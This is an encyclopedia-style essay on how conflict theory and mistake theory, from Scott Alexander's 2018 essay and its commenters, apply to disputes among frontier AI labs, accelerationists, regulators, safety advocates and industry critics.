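# Conflict theory and mistake theory in disputes over AI

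## What conflict theory and mistake theory say

Conflict theory and mistake theory are two explanations of why people disagree about politics and policy. According to mistake theory, a disagreement persists because someone is wrong about how to reach goals that both sides share. According to conflict theory, it persists because the sides have incompatible interests or values, so agreeing on every fact would not end it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave the two theories their current form in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). Many of his readers belonged to the rationalist community. This community consists of the people and institutions around LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and related forums, many of whom worked early on the risks of AI. The essay was about Marxists and economists, but people now also use the terms in arguments about AI.

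Suppose a company that trains large AI models lobbies against a safety bill. A mistake theorist wonders whether the company or the bill's sponsor has misjudged its effects, while a conflict theorist asks what the company stands to lose if it passes. Three groups in particular attract both kinds of explanation. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster and that most proposed restraints do harm. Regulators are the legislators and officials who write and enforce the rules, and their critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it ought to restrain.

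### Doctors and soldiers

Alexander was responding to an article in the magazine *Jacobite*. It accused socialists of expecting ideology to take care of the practical side of government, and so never talking about principal-agent problems (when someone who acts on your behalf has their own aims) or rent-seeking (getting rich through political favours without producing anything). Alexander tried to imagine how a Marxist would reply, and remembered a distinction he had seen a commenter called no_bear_so_low make.

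The commenter's Reddit post from October 2017, *Socialism, communism and marxism pt* (no_bear_so_low, 2017), discussed a survey in which communists' level of distrust was closer to the alt-right's than to the mainstream left's. The post argued that this was unsurprising, since the hard left and the hard right both tend to hold a conflict theory of politics. They see irreconcilable interests and many zero-sum games, in which one side gains only what the other loses, and this view makes them cynical about politics. The term "conflict theory" is older than the post. Sociologists have long contrasted conflict theory, which descends from Marx and explains social order by struggle between groups, with structural functionalism, which explains institutions by what they contribute to keeping a society going. *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of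 the effective altruism movement, traces the pair to that contrast. The match is loose, because a functionalist can explain why a society holds together without supposing that anybody in it has reasoned about policy, well or badly.

Alexander says mistake theorists see politics as medicine. In their view, the state is ill, and everyone wants it to recover but disagrees about the diagnosis and treatment. He says conflict theorists see politics as war, in which blocs with different interests fight over whom the state will serve. Alexander presents most of the other differences between the two theories as following from these views.

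Mistake theorists are like doctors discussing a patient. They need debate because each of them knows something the others don't. Conflict theorists are more like soldiers, and they consider debate secondary. Alexander's example is a worker who asks for a raise. The worker and his boss may exchange reasons, but both know they are on opposite sides, and bargaining power decides most of the outcome. The two camps also disagree about expertise. Mistake theorists love examples of policies that backfire, such as anti-drug lessons that increase drug use, because they show that intuition fails and research is needed. Conflict theorists suspect that such examples are a convenient excuse. In their view, whenever someone proposes taking a little money from the rich, an expert claims to prove that this would cause a catastrophe, and just enough people believe it.

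Mistake theorists want to save the world by making officials and voters smarter, and they distrust passion because it doesn't help anyone find the right answer. Conflict theorists want more passion, because they think the powerful already work together and the weak can win only by organising. The two also disagree about free speech. Mistake theorists think that punishing dissent makes a debate's conclusions untrustworthy, just as a patient couldn't trust the advice of a hospital whose owner, a drug company, sacks any doctor who prescribes a rival's product. Conflict theorists tend to see open debate as a way for the enemy to persuade their side to give up.

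Each camp also has an account of the other. Mistake theorists think conflict theorists never learned the principle of charity, which is to assume an opponent is sincere and reasonable unless there is strong evidence otherwise. They think the remedy is to teach it. Conflict theorists think mistake theorists are on the enemy's side, at best because their neutrality favours whoever already has power. Alexander asked his readers to guess how a conflict theorist would answer the *Jacobite* article. The answer he gave was an article in another magazine, *The Baffler*, that attacked the economics behind the *Jacobite* piece as racist, rather than a patient essay on why conflict theory describes the world better.

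### Easy and hard versions

Alexander then split each view into an easy and a hard version. Easy mistake theorists think our problems come from stupid people making simple errors. Hard mistake theorists think the questions are complicated and nobody has enough evidence yet. Alexander's example is the minimum wage, on which studies contradict each other. Easy conflict theorists think our problems come from villains who want evil things. Hard conflict theorists think they come from a clash between worldviews that an outsider can understand, as when some people want to spread modern industry to end poverty and others want to preserve traditional cultures.

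In disputes over AI, an easy mistake theory is that accelerationists dismiss the risk of catastrophe only because they have never read the arguments for it. A hard mistake theory is that two researchers who both want AI systems to stay under human control disagree about whether today's training methods will keep working on far more capable systems, a question no experiment has yet settled. An easy conflict theory is that the heads of the frontier labs know their product may kill people and sell it anyway for the money. A hard conflict theory is that two people could agree on every probability and still vote differently. For example, someone with a dying parent might accept a small added risk of disaster to get new medicines ten years sooner, while someone else would refuse that risk however soon the medicines came.

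In the easy version of each theory, the other side has no case. The hard versions allow for decent and intelligent opponents, and they differ on whether better evidence would bring the two sides closer together, which can be checked, at least in principle.

Alexander's own verdict was tentative. He had been a hard mistake theorist about most things, he wrote, but had treated conflict theorists as people making an easy mistake, and he now thought this wrong of him. He still judged conflict theory "probably a less helpful way of viewing the world in general", while granting that both could be partly true and that he was less sure of himself than before. (He returned to the question, with more confidence, in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*.)

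Within a month, Richard Ngo (2018) disagreed with that verdict in *In defence of conflict theory*. The EA Forum entry cites his argument that mistake theory may well be more useful at present but was probably less useful for most of the past. Progressive taxation exists because people set out to tax the rich, not because they were trying to design a more rational tax code. The largest gains in a field often come from overruling those who profit from the status quo. The entry also includes the reply that conflict theory is a poor guide to whether to fight entrenched interests or work around them. But that is true only if conflict theorists can't reason about means, and a number of Alexander's readers told him that they could.

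### Diagnosis, conduct and persons

Alexander collected the best responses five days after the essay, in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). A common complaint was that his conflict theorist was a cartoon. He replied that his mistake theorist was an equally absurd cartoon, a person who believes that tobacco executives simply read the health statistics differently. The reply is fair, but one Tumblr user had a more specific objection. The user wrote that even if Alexander were a paid mouthpiece, proving him wrong on the technical merits would still be the first priority, because calling him a mouthpiece would persuade nobody. People in a fight want good arguments and clever allies. Alexander accepted this and narrowed the distinction. He now said that some people choose a side because of the debate, while others debate because it helps their side and might be just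 as happy with propaganda if it worked equally well.

Much of the confusion comes from using the labels for three separate things. They can refer to a diagnosis of why certain people disagree, a rule about whether to argue with opponents or organise against them, or a description of the two types of people who supposedly exist.

People combine diagnoses and rules of conduct freely. Ben Wave, a Marxist reader in the same collection, pairs a conflict diagnosis with a cooperative rule of conduct. He thinks it naive to expect everyone to share his ultimate values and wants to take power from the powerful, but he prefers to do it by negotiating with opponents who are willing to negotiate. The opposite combination is just as coherent. A campaigner may believe that the heads of the frontier labs are honestly mistaken and still march outside their offices because she thinks there is too little time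 to persuade them.

John Schilling, another commenter, tried to extend mistake theory to all disputes. He argued that a mistake theorist can admit that the rich and the poor each want what the other has, and still say they are mistaken to fight over it. Both sides would nearly always do better with a negotiated settlement, in his view, and the balance of power allows only a narrow range of settlements. This may be good advice, but as a diagnosis it is too broad, because almost any war would then count as a misunderstanding and it becomes hard to say what would be evidence against the theory.

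Whether people diagnose a dispute as a conflict or a mistake affects how they act, and LessWrong's wiki article *Conflict vs Mistake* uses game theory to show how. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Over many rounds, a strategy called tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) can sustain cooperation, because a player who defects can expect retaliation in the next round. But if players sometimes make a move they did not intend, a single slip can start a cycle of retaliation. If accidental defection and accidental cooperation are equally likely, the players end up cooperating only half the time.

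A more forgiving strategy always copies cooperation but copies defection only 90% of the time. Let *p* be the long-run share of cooperative moves when both players use it, and let one move in a hundred be a slip. A player then intends to cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.9*p*, and *p* settles where

*p* = 0.01 + 0.98(0.1 + 0.9*p*),

which gives about 92%. Forgiving one defection in ten is enough to end most of the feuding. Against a player who defects on purpose, the same leniency is a gift.

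How much to punish therefore depends on how many of the defections are accidents. Regulators and the public face this choice when a frontier lab breaks a safety commitment (a public promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety). The wiki article overstates the contrast, though. Its mistake theorist concludes that punishing accidents is pointless, but the prospect of a fine also makes people more careful.

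The description of persons is the weakest of the three. Alexander's evidence for it came from a survey of his readers, reported in *SSC Survey Data On Models Of Political Conflict* (2018). One question was whether intellectual or moral failure is the bigger reason some people are wrong about politics. About 80% of his readers chose intellectual failure, compared with 60% of a comparison group from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Among the readers, 87% of libertarians and 81% of liberals chose it, compared with 65% of the alt-right and 62% of Marxists. He then combined several items into a scale from 0 (most mistake theorist) to 1 (most conflict theorist). Marxists averaged 0.54, the alt-right 0.43 and liberals 0.26. The correlations between the items were mostly positive, but he called them unremarkable.

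Political camps do differ somewhat in their answers, but it is less clear that the survey measured the difference between conflict theory and mistake theory. In the main question, respondents had to assume that the other side was wrong and choose whether to blame faulty reasoning or bad motives. Neither answer fit the view of one commenter, dansimonicouldbewrong, who saw politics as competition between coalitions of interest that are neither righteous nor evil. Alexander conceded that he would now phrase the question differently. Another commenter, Sniffnoy, thought that the labels named clusters of traits that happen to occur together, and warned against treating them as definitions.

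Other readers doubted that people stay in one camp. One observed that people often treat policy questions as mistakes when talking with friends and as conflicts when talking with outsiders. Another, Nootropic Cormorant, asked whether the distinction described situations and debates better than it described people and ideologies.

An exchange from the following year shows a problem with sorting people into conflict theorists and mistake theorists. Alexander had defended billionaires' charitable giving against its critics. In *Response To (SlateStarCodex): Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) agreed with his central points but expected them to convince nobody, because the critics were all "pure conflict theorists" and Alexander had failed to see them that way. (Others have since made a similar complaint that the rationalist community gives AI companies too much benefit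 of the doubt.) Alexander replied in the comments with counterexamples. Rob Reich, a prominent critic, had thanked him for taking his writing seriously and promised an answer. The journalist Dylan Matthews had once opposed work on AI risk but changed his mind after reading the arguments. Mowshowitz granted that these were good data and added that a conflict theorist can be a basically good person. Alexander then noticed that they might be using the term differently. He wrote that he took a conflict theorist to be someone who thinks disagreement is driven more by self-interest than by honest error.

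Later writers proposed a simpler usage that applies the labels to individual explanations rather than to people. The same safety researcher can then hold a mistake theory of her quarrel with a colleague at a frontier lab and a conflict theory of her quarrel with the lab's lobbyist. Anyone can check each explanation against what the colleague and the lobbyist do.

### Where self-interest fits

One remaining objection, which goes back to the article that started the discussion, is that public choice theory and mechanism design are hard to classify as either conflict theories or mistake theories. Public choice theory is the branch of economics that models voters, politicians and officials as pursuing their own interests, just as economists model buyers and sellers. Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Both assume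 that interests clash, as conflict theory does, but treat the clash as a technical problem, as mistake theory would.

Alexander had classed this kind of thinking as mistake theory, which the Tumblr user unknought found bizarre. Unknought argued that principal-agent problems and rent-seeking are ways in which powerful people want something different from the rest of us, and "if conflict theory means anything, it means that." Unknought said the hospital example had the same flaw. A patient who discovers that a drug company controls his doctor has discovered a conflict of interest, which gives him a very good reason to view that prescription as a conflict theorist would.

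In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* Alexander admitted that his descriptions had not captured what he meant. He kept public choice on the mistake side, but now because its practitioners view the contest from above and adjust its rules, while a conflict theorist would try to win it. His examples of such adjustments include federalism, religious freedom, and an agreement to let unbiased scientists run a study and to accept the result. LessWrong's article instead treats public choice as support for conflict theory, because if people respond rationally to incentives, their bad behaviour is deliberate.

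Public choice theory can defensibly be classified as either conflict theory or mistake theory, because it combines a conflict theorist's diagnosis with a mistake theorist's rule of conduct. A conflict theorist will still ask who writes the rules, since whoever designs them has interests too. People worried about regulatory capture are asking the same question about AI law.

In AI, a standard case of the mixture is a race dynamic, in which each developer does better by hurrying whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. The developers' interests clash because each gains by hurrying while the rest hold back, but none of them need be mistaken about anything. A rule that bound all of them might help, while exposing a villain or explaining the danger to people who already understand it would not help much.

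A last difficulty concerns sincerity. The commenter Butlerian proposed that the whole distinction depends on whether you believe some participants are shills, people who argue for what they don't believe because they profit from it. If you do, you stop listening for the truth and start looking for weak points. Alexander replied that, apart from lobbyists and publicists, he almost never believes anyone is a shill in this sense, since a think tank with an agenda can recruit people who already agree with it. As a counterexample to crude self-interest, he noted that he, a psychiatrist, had argued for letting psychologists prescribe drugs, which would reduce psychiatrists' income and status. Economists would call that a costly signal, an action that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not accept the loss it brings.

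But he did allow that class and ideology give people biases, which they then push more or less honestly. He noticed that this sounds a lot like mistake theory again, since one could presumably argue people out of a bias. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a person reasons sincerely but his desires or incentives tilt him towards a convenient conclusion. It fits neither definition well. The person is sincerely mistaken, as in mistake theory, but his interests explain why he went wrong in that direction. Showing him the error may not be enough, because the incentive remains after the argument ends.

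## The case that AI disputes are mostly honest error

The most direct mistake theory of the AI dispute starts from self-interest, which conflict theorists usually cite as a reason for suspicion. If advanced AI could kill everyone, it could kill the people who build it, and they presumably want to live. *We're all in this together*, a LessWrong post from around December 2023, concludes that hardly anyone hastening that outcome is doing so on purpose. The author appears to be Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group that works on the mathematical theory of AI agents.

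The post is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. A superintelligence is aligned if it does what its designers intend and misaligned if it pursues something else. Building a superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, so the danger is that somebody will build one before anyone knows how to align it.

### The argument step by step

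The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it.
2. An aligned superintelligence would give nearly everyone an extremely good life, whoever built it.
3. Hardly any other outcome is possible.
4. Wealth, power and the top job at an AI company will therefore lose their value, since the dead can't use them and people in a utopia don't need them.
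5. Builders want to live, and will act accordingly if they believe all this.
6. So builders who raise the risk of the deadly outcome are acting against their own interests, and must be confused.

The case depends mostly on the claims that outcomes are close to all-or-nothing and that AI builders believe this, or would once someone showed them. Its other claims are weaker than they look but easier to fix.

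A misaligned superintelligence could kill its builders only if it were so capable that they could neither contain it nor hide from it. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that AI progress has no ceiling at human level, so systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a LessWrong post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that someone could build a superintelligence and leave people alive. A commenter answered that the book's title never ruled this out. It is reasonable to say that more than a billion people would die if the nuclear powers launched most of their missiles, even though they could all aim at the ocean. The argument about builders requires only a large risk, because most people who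 are already rich would refuse a one-in-ten chance of death in return for getting richer.

Whether an aligned superintelligence would be good for nearly everyone depends on its designers. Thane Ruthenis, who agreed with much of the post, objected in the comments that the utopias of most people, companies and governments would mean death or misery for most others. He would not enjoy a world in which North Korea or a ruthless corporation had solved alignment. Tetraspace makes the same point about research organisations in *Alignment to Evil*. A superintelligence can hit any narrow target, so an organisation with no commitment to the common good will choose one that suits itself. Leake has argued elsewhere on LessWrong that one person or small group is enough, provided they want everybody's values to count. If so, it matters a great deal who builds it first, contrary to the premise.

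The claim about wealth and power annoyed several readers. One defender said that a medieval peasant who walked into a modern grocery store would think it close to magic, so nobody should expect a world with superintelligence to look familiar. Another commenter replied that the peasant would soon recognise the village market, because people would still be paying for food. But money doesn't have to disappear for the argument to work. It only has to be true that an extra billion dollars adds little to what everyone already has. (Some readers also thought that builders would gain more than bystanders, which is a separate objection.)

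### The two claims that carry the weight

Suppose the head of a frontier lab values death at 0 and a future shaped by his own lab at 1. If he holds back, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and his lab shapes the future in 30% of the cases where it does. If he races, the chance of survival falls to 70%, but his lab shapes the future in 60% of the surviving cases. These numbers are invented, but they show what the all-or-nothing claim does. If a future shaped by a rival is worth 0.95 to him, the two choices come to

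holding back: 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.77
racing: 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.69

and racing is a mistake even for a selfish man. If the rival's future is worth only 0.3 to him, holding back gives about 0.41 and racing about 0.50. He now does better by racing, and he isn't confused about anything.

The case for honest error is therefore strongest if all the futures in which people survive are about equally good. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives a reason to doubt that they are. It distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we survive, and argues that the two deserve roughly similar priority. Flourishing probably offers more room for improvement and has fewer people working on it, though progress may be harder. Some futures are hard to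 classify under this distinction. *Varieties of Doom* discusses CelestAI, a fictional superintelligence that gives each uploaded human mind a circle of artificial friends, who are full people but exist only to be ideal companions for that human. Many people would fight to prevent such a world even though nobody has to die in it.

The other claim concerns what builders believe. People can't act on a shared interest in survival if they don't know they have it. If builders expect a prosperous world with winners and losers, they are competing for a share of it, and the dispute looks to them like a conflict. The post's author replied in the comments that almost nobody would choose to be rich now and dead in five years over being less rich now and living in utopia forever. On this view, the problem is that builders don't realise they face this choice.

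One reader answered that no individual faces that choice. Each person changes the odds by a tiny amount and keeps all of his own gain, much as a tourist who flies to Bali barely affects the climate. He does better for himself by carrying on whenever his gain is greater than the value of the future at stake multiplied by the small amount he adds to the chance of losing it. This is a better excuse for an ordinary programmer than for the head of a frontier lab, whose decisions affect the odds much more, though he also gives up more by stopping.

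Some AI builders certainly believe part of the argument. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They know about the danger, so their mistake has to be subtler. They may misjudge the size of the risk, for instance, or wrongly think that their own lab reduces it. Leake blames sunk costs, arguing that clear-headed people who had not already put so much into AI would see the problem. In Leake's view, even a wholly selfish person would do better to donate to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns to slow AI down, than to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

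### Unsettled science and changed minds

People who favour this view can point out that informed people disagree even when they have little to gain. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Money does not explain the difference between his figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave a median of about 0.4%.

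A commenter on *We're all in this together* tried to reduce the disagreement to one unknown number, the ratio between the usefulness of the most capable AI anyone could build and that of the most capable AI humans could control. If the uncontrolled system is only twice as useful, the commenter argued, people should build as fast as possible, because the systems they control can hold off the ones that escape. If it is a thousand times as useful, they shouldn't build it. Someone who builds while giving the low ratio a 90% chance and the high one 10% is accepting almost a 10% chance of catastrophe. The commenter asked whether any experiment could measure the ratio, and nobody in the thread had one. Two honest people could easily guess differently, so this is a good example of a hard mistake theory.

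The best evidence that argument can settle such disputes would be people who changed their minds because of it. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did, partly because of the performance of large language models. He had also come to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains, since thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it all at once, while people pass on what they know slowly, in words.

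Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, already knew the arguments about losing control of AI and had debated them in public in 2019. But he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he cut his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades, and he has since spoken of his fears for his grandson's future.

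Both men went against their own narrow interests. Hinton gave up a job, and both had to accept that their life's work might do great harm. A simple conflict theory of AI researchers does not easily explain that. But the arguments that a superintelligence might escape human control had been in print for years, and it was seeing what the new systems could do that changed their minds. Neither man ran a frontier lab, either. The clearest case of someone persuaded by the arguments themselves is Dylan Matthews, the journalist Alexander mentioned to Mowshowitz, and he had no AI company to lose.

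LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He thinks language models lack what human-level intelligence requires. A conflict theorist will point out that LeCun was working for Meta at the time, but Hinton was working for Google when he changed his mind.

### How the view explains each group

On this account, frontier labs misjudge the risk. Their leaders may accept that it exists but be too confident that their methods will control it. Others make the simpler error of thinking superintelligence is impossible. One commenter on *The Problem* agreed that lots of people think this and therefore greatly underrate the danger. People who assume the most skilled humans are already near the limit of ability will see little reason to fear a machine that matches them.

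Accelerationists either underrate the risk or overrate the cost of delay. In the comments on *We're all in this together*, the reader who proposed the ratio also gave a sympathetic account of accelerationism. On that account, a ban leaves everyone to die of old age and ends as soon as one country breaks it, and for someone sure that other countries won't stop, going faster is less bad than falling behind. Ruthenis disputed the facts. He argued that AI could speed up other research even if it stayed at its current level, and that medicine might defeat ageing within 20 or 30 years without more general AI. He also thought the race had two stable outcomes. In one, every power rushes and has about a 1% chance of winning. In the other, they all respect a ban that somebody is willing to enforce, and each keeps an even chance. The other reader replied that the naval treaties after the First World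 War had collapsed as their signatories bent the rules. Both wanted humanity to survive, but they disagreed about whether treaties hold.

Regulators lack information. Ruthenis compared AI to an asteroid heading for Earth, and argued that the Chinese government would take either threat seriously if someone showed it the evidence. But no government has yet had direct evidence of a superintelligence, and warnings can backfire. Another reader pointed out that if a researcher tells officials an AI could overthrow a government within hours, it sounds like a weapon they had better get immediately. Ruthenis agreed, and suggested presenting AI as an accident risk, like a device that its makers hope to use as a source of energy but that might crack the planet.

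### Explain, publish, demonstrate, advise

If builders and officials are honestly mistaken, researchers should correct them by explaining the arguments to people at the labs, publishing findings, demonstrating dangerous behaviour in real systems and advising governments. LessWrong's wiki article *Conflict vs Mistake* also advises against punishing people for accidents. Persuasion is a practical place to start, because most researchers have no money or votes to bargain with and can offer only arguments.

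The histories of Hinton and Bengio suggest that demonstrations persuade better than essays, at least with scientists. But Leake tentatively thinks demonstrations do more harm than good, because some people who see a powerful AI will be frightened while others will want to build one, and a single capable builder is enough to kill everyone. Leake's biggest criticism of OpenAI is that it turned its models into products and started a public frenzy, when Leake would rather it had kept them in-house. Leake has also unlisted some posts for fear that careless readers would spread dangerous ideas.

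A mistake theorist can consistently support withholding information, though the position is odd because people withhold information only from those they don't trust to use it well. An honest reader can draw the wrong lesson from a demonstration, or learn how to build something dangerous before learning why he shouldn't. Private advice avoids some of the problem, since a researcher can show a worrying result to a lab's safety team or a regulator without telling everyone else how to reproduce it.

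## The case that AI disputes are clashes of interest

People who see AI disputes as clashes of interest disagree about whose interests clash. Some members of the rationalist community say that frontier labs want power and will give up safety to get it. Critics of the AI industry as a whole say that talk of extinction helps the labs sell their products. Others, including some accelerationists, say that the people who warn of extinction benefit from their warnings.

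### A lab that keeps safety while it is cheap

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis thought that evidence could persuade even the Chinese government to take the danger seriously, but he is less hopeful about frontier labs. In 2026 he described a lab as an organisation that maximises its own power and whose safety work is a set of shallow habits. By safety work he means everything from alignment researchers and internal policies to the leaders' belief that they are responsible people. He says all of it has some effect on what the lab does, but the lab bends or discards any part that seriously gets in the way of its power.

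Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Suppose a safety team asks for a small share of the lab's computing power. The managers agree because the request hardly slows anything down, and employees can truthfully say that their company spends a lot of money on safety. Later the team asks to delay an important release. The managers look for reasons to refuse and find some, perhaps that a less careful rival would take the lead. Most of the staff accept this, and those who don't will resign or lose their jobs. After several rounds, the remaining staff sincerely believe the reasons for not delaying, and no release is ever delayed.

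This is a conflict theory because the lab's interest in power conflicts with the public's interest in safety, and a better argument won't change that. If the argument persuades an employee, she will leave and the lab will replace her.

A lab of this kind should pay for safety research as long as the research takes little from the work of making models more capable. It should speak well of regulation in general and fail to support any law that would actually hold it back. Its promises should last until they become expensive. (One of Ruthenis's examples is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which didn't get the computing power that the company had promised it.)

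One reader suggested a mild exception. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, partly because its members no longer trusted what he told them. He was back within days. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of the company, explains why in the Democracy Now! interview *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025). Altman was arranging a sale that would have let some employees cash in shares worth millions of dollars, and they feared it would collapse without him. Microsoft and the other investors also had money at stake, and all of them pressed for his return. The board's decision counts against the model, since a power-maximising lab shouldn't have had such a board, but the pressure that brought Altman back fits it well.

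Ruthenis also named a test in advance, which few conflict theorists do. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of their partnership, and he wrote that he would think better of the company if it kept its terms and didn't quietly give way later, or if it was badly hurt by losing the partnership but remained a frontier lab. But if the government destroyed Anthropic for refusing, he would conclude that a lab with scruples soon stops being a frontier lab, so even a principled refusal could confirm his model.

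The word "cheap" causes similar trouble. If observers decide whether a safety measure is cheap only after a lab has adopted it, every adopted measure will look cheap. They would need to set a threshold beforehand, such as a three-month delay to a flagship model, and then see whether any lab crosses it. Another reader pointed out that it is often unclear which of two decisions would give a lab more power, and that its leaders' values can then determine the choice. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that safety work can be very valuable even if it is cheap for the lab.

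### Reasons to say that AI is coming soon

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She thought that several pressures led people to predict too early a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

One pressure was money. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project got €1.3 billion from the EU, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Another pressure was fear of a rival. In the 1980s Japan's government started a large project to build AI, which also failed. Taylor thought people had used the supposed gap between countries to justify more spending, much as the US Air Force had done with a supposed missile gap. She saw a similar argument from people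 who said that they must build AGI first because others would build it carelessly. They also said they had to discuss strategy in private, which kept their claims from outsiders who might have found fault with them.

Taylor's last piece of evidence was how AI researchers treated critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2018 that a pioneer of deep learning now seemed to agree with him about its limits, a professor named Zachary Lipton criticised him for claiming credit. She saw this as a field punishing a whistleblower. Lipton replied politely in the comments that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon.

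Other readers listed incentives to give late forecasts. Researchers who had lived through an "AI winter", when funding dried up after a period of hype, didn't want to promise too much again. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were all on record at the time as saying that AGI was a long way off. Scott Alexander complained that he could imagine an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards late forecasts, or in favour of almost anything. Taylor replied that she couldn't write about every bias in one essay. But if there are pressures in both directions, somebody has to estimate which is bigger before concluding that the forecasts are too early, and she hadn't done that.

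Six years later, another commenter returned to the thread and admitted they had been much too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated, whatever their incentives.

### Doom as advertising

Unlike Taylor and Ruthenis, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna don't take the possibility of dangerous AI seriously. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse". They think the numbers come from fantasy, and that the question distracts lawmakers from people whom automated systems have already hurt. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front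 of his daughters because a face-recognition search had matched his driving licence photo to footage of somebody else.

On their account, warnings of doom help the companies in two ways. The warnings make the product seem very powerful, since it would have to be to end the world, and they direct attention to harms that haven't happened yet, for which nobody can sue. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast episode about the book, Bender calls doomerism another kind of hype, because optimists and pessimists both say that AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about whether it will turn out well.

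Hao gives an example. She says that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment, he told them that the real worry was future AI systems escaping from data centres, and they turned to regulating future systems. After Donald Trump returned to office, Altman told the Senate that America needed light regulation to stay ahead of China and couldn't have fifty states making fifty sets of rules. The House of Representatives soon passed a bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. Hao says she doesn't know how the ban got into the bill, but she thinks the timing was no coincidence. In her account, Altman's reasons changed completely between the two hearings, but both times what he asked for would have put little burden on OpenAI's existing products, which is more like bargaining than changing his mind.

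Neither book's case depends on the warnings being lies. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says it is hard to tell whether Altman believes in AGI as a saviour or destroyer, or just finds other people's belief politically useful. Bender and Hanna say that people who sell AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing.

The argument depends on the danger being imaginary, or at least remote. If AI could kill everyone, a senator who asks about it isn't being distracted. Hao cites a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of long-standing AI researchers outside the industry doubted that the field was on a path to AGI. However, a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, argues that Bender and Hanna's account of what AI can do would have been fair in 2020 but is now out of date. It adds that they admit they don't use the technology. This is a serious weakness,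 because a reader who finds that AI can do much more than the book allows has less reason to trust the book on what AI will never do.

The account also explains company executives better than it explains their critics. Bengio was at Schumer's forum too, and he had no AI product to sell. Hinton's resignation from Google is also hard to explain this way, though Bender and Hanna recall that he and two students had earlier sold Google a company with no product for $44 million. He could afford to leave, so his resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been from someone who needed the salary.

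### The charge against people who warn

The same suspicion can fall on safety advocates. The strongest version of the charge begins with their jobs, which exist because donors believe that AI may kill everyone. A researcher who concluded that the risk was small would undermine the case for funding her own job. Warnings also bring status. A think tank that says a new technology holds great promise and great danger gives officials a reason to consult think tanks. One of Taylor's commenters made this point, and thought that nonprofits and academics have even stronger reasons than businesses to call a technology dangerous. The remedies that advocates propose, such as licences and safety tests, would need people with their expertise to run them. Events can't easily prove the advocates wrong either, because if no disaster happens, it may still be coming, or the warnings may have prevented it.

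Much of the charge concerns effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and has put a lot of it into AI risk. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that journalists rarely tell readers how far effective altruists and rationalists have shaped the discussion. Fast Company Middle East says the two movements "engineered" the story of annihilation. A press report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington who says policymakers have come to take the danger for granted because they hear about it constantly, and that nobody stopped to ask whether there was a risk. The researcher spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding.

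Some advocates have also put money into the race they warn about. Salon (2024) singles out Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has said that the race to AGI could kill everyone. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, so he could gain from the race while being an authority on why it should stop. Hao suspects that control is also a motive. She says that both the people at OpenAI who expected utopia and those who expected extinction decided that they had to be the ones in charge of the technology.

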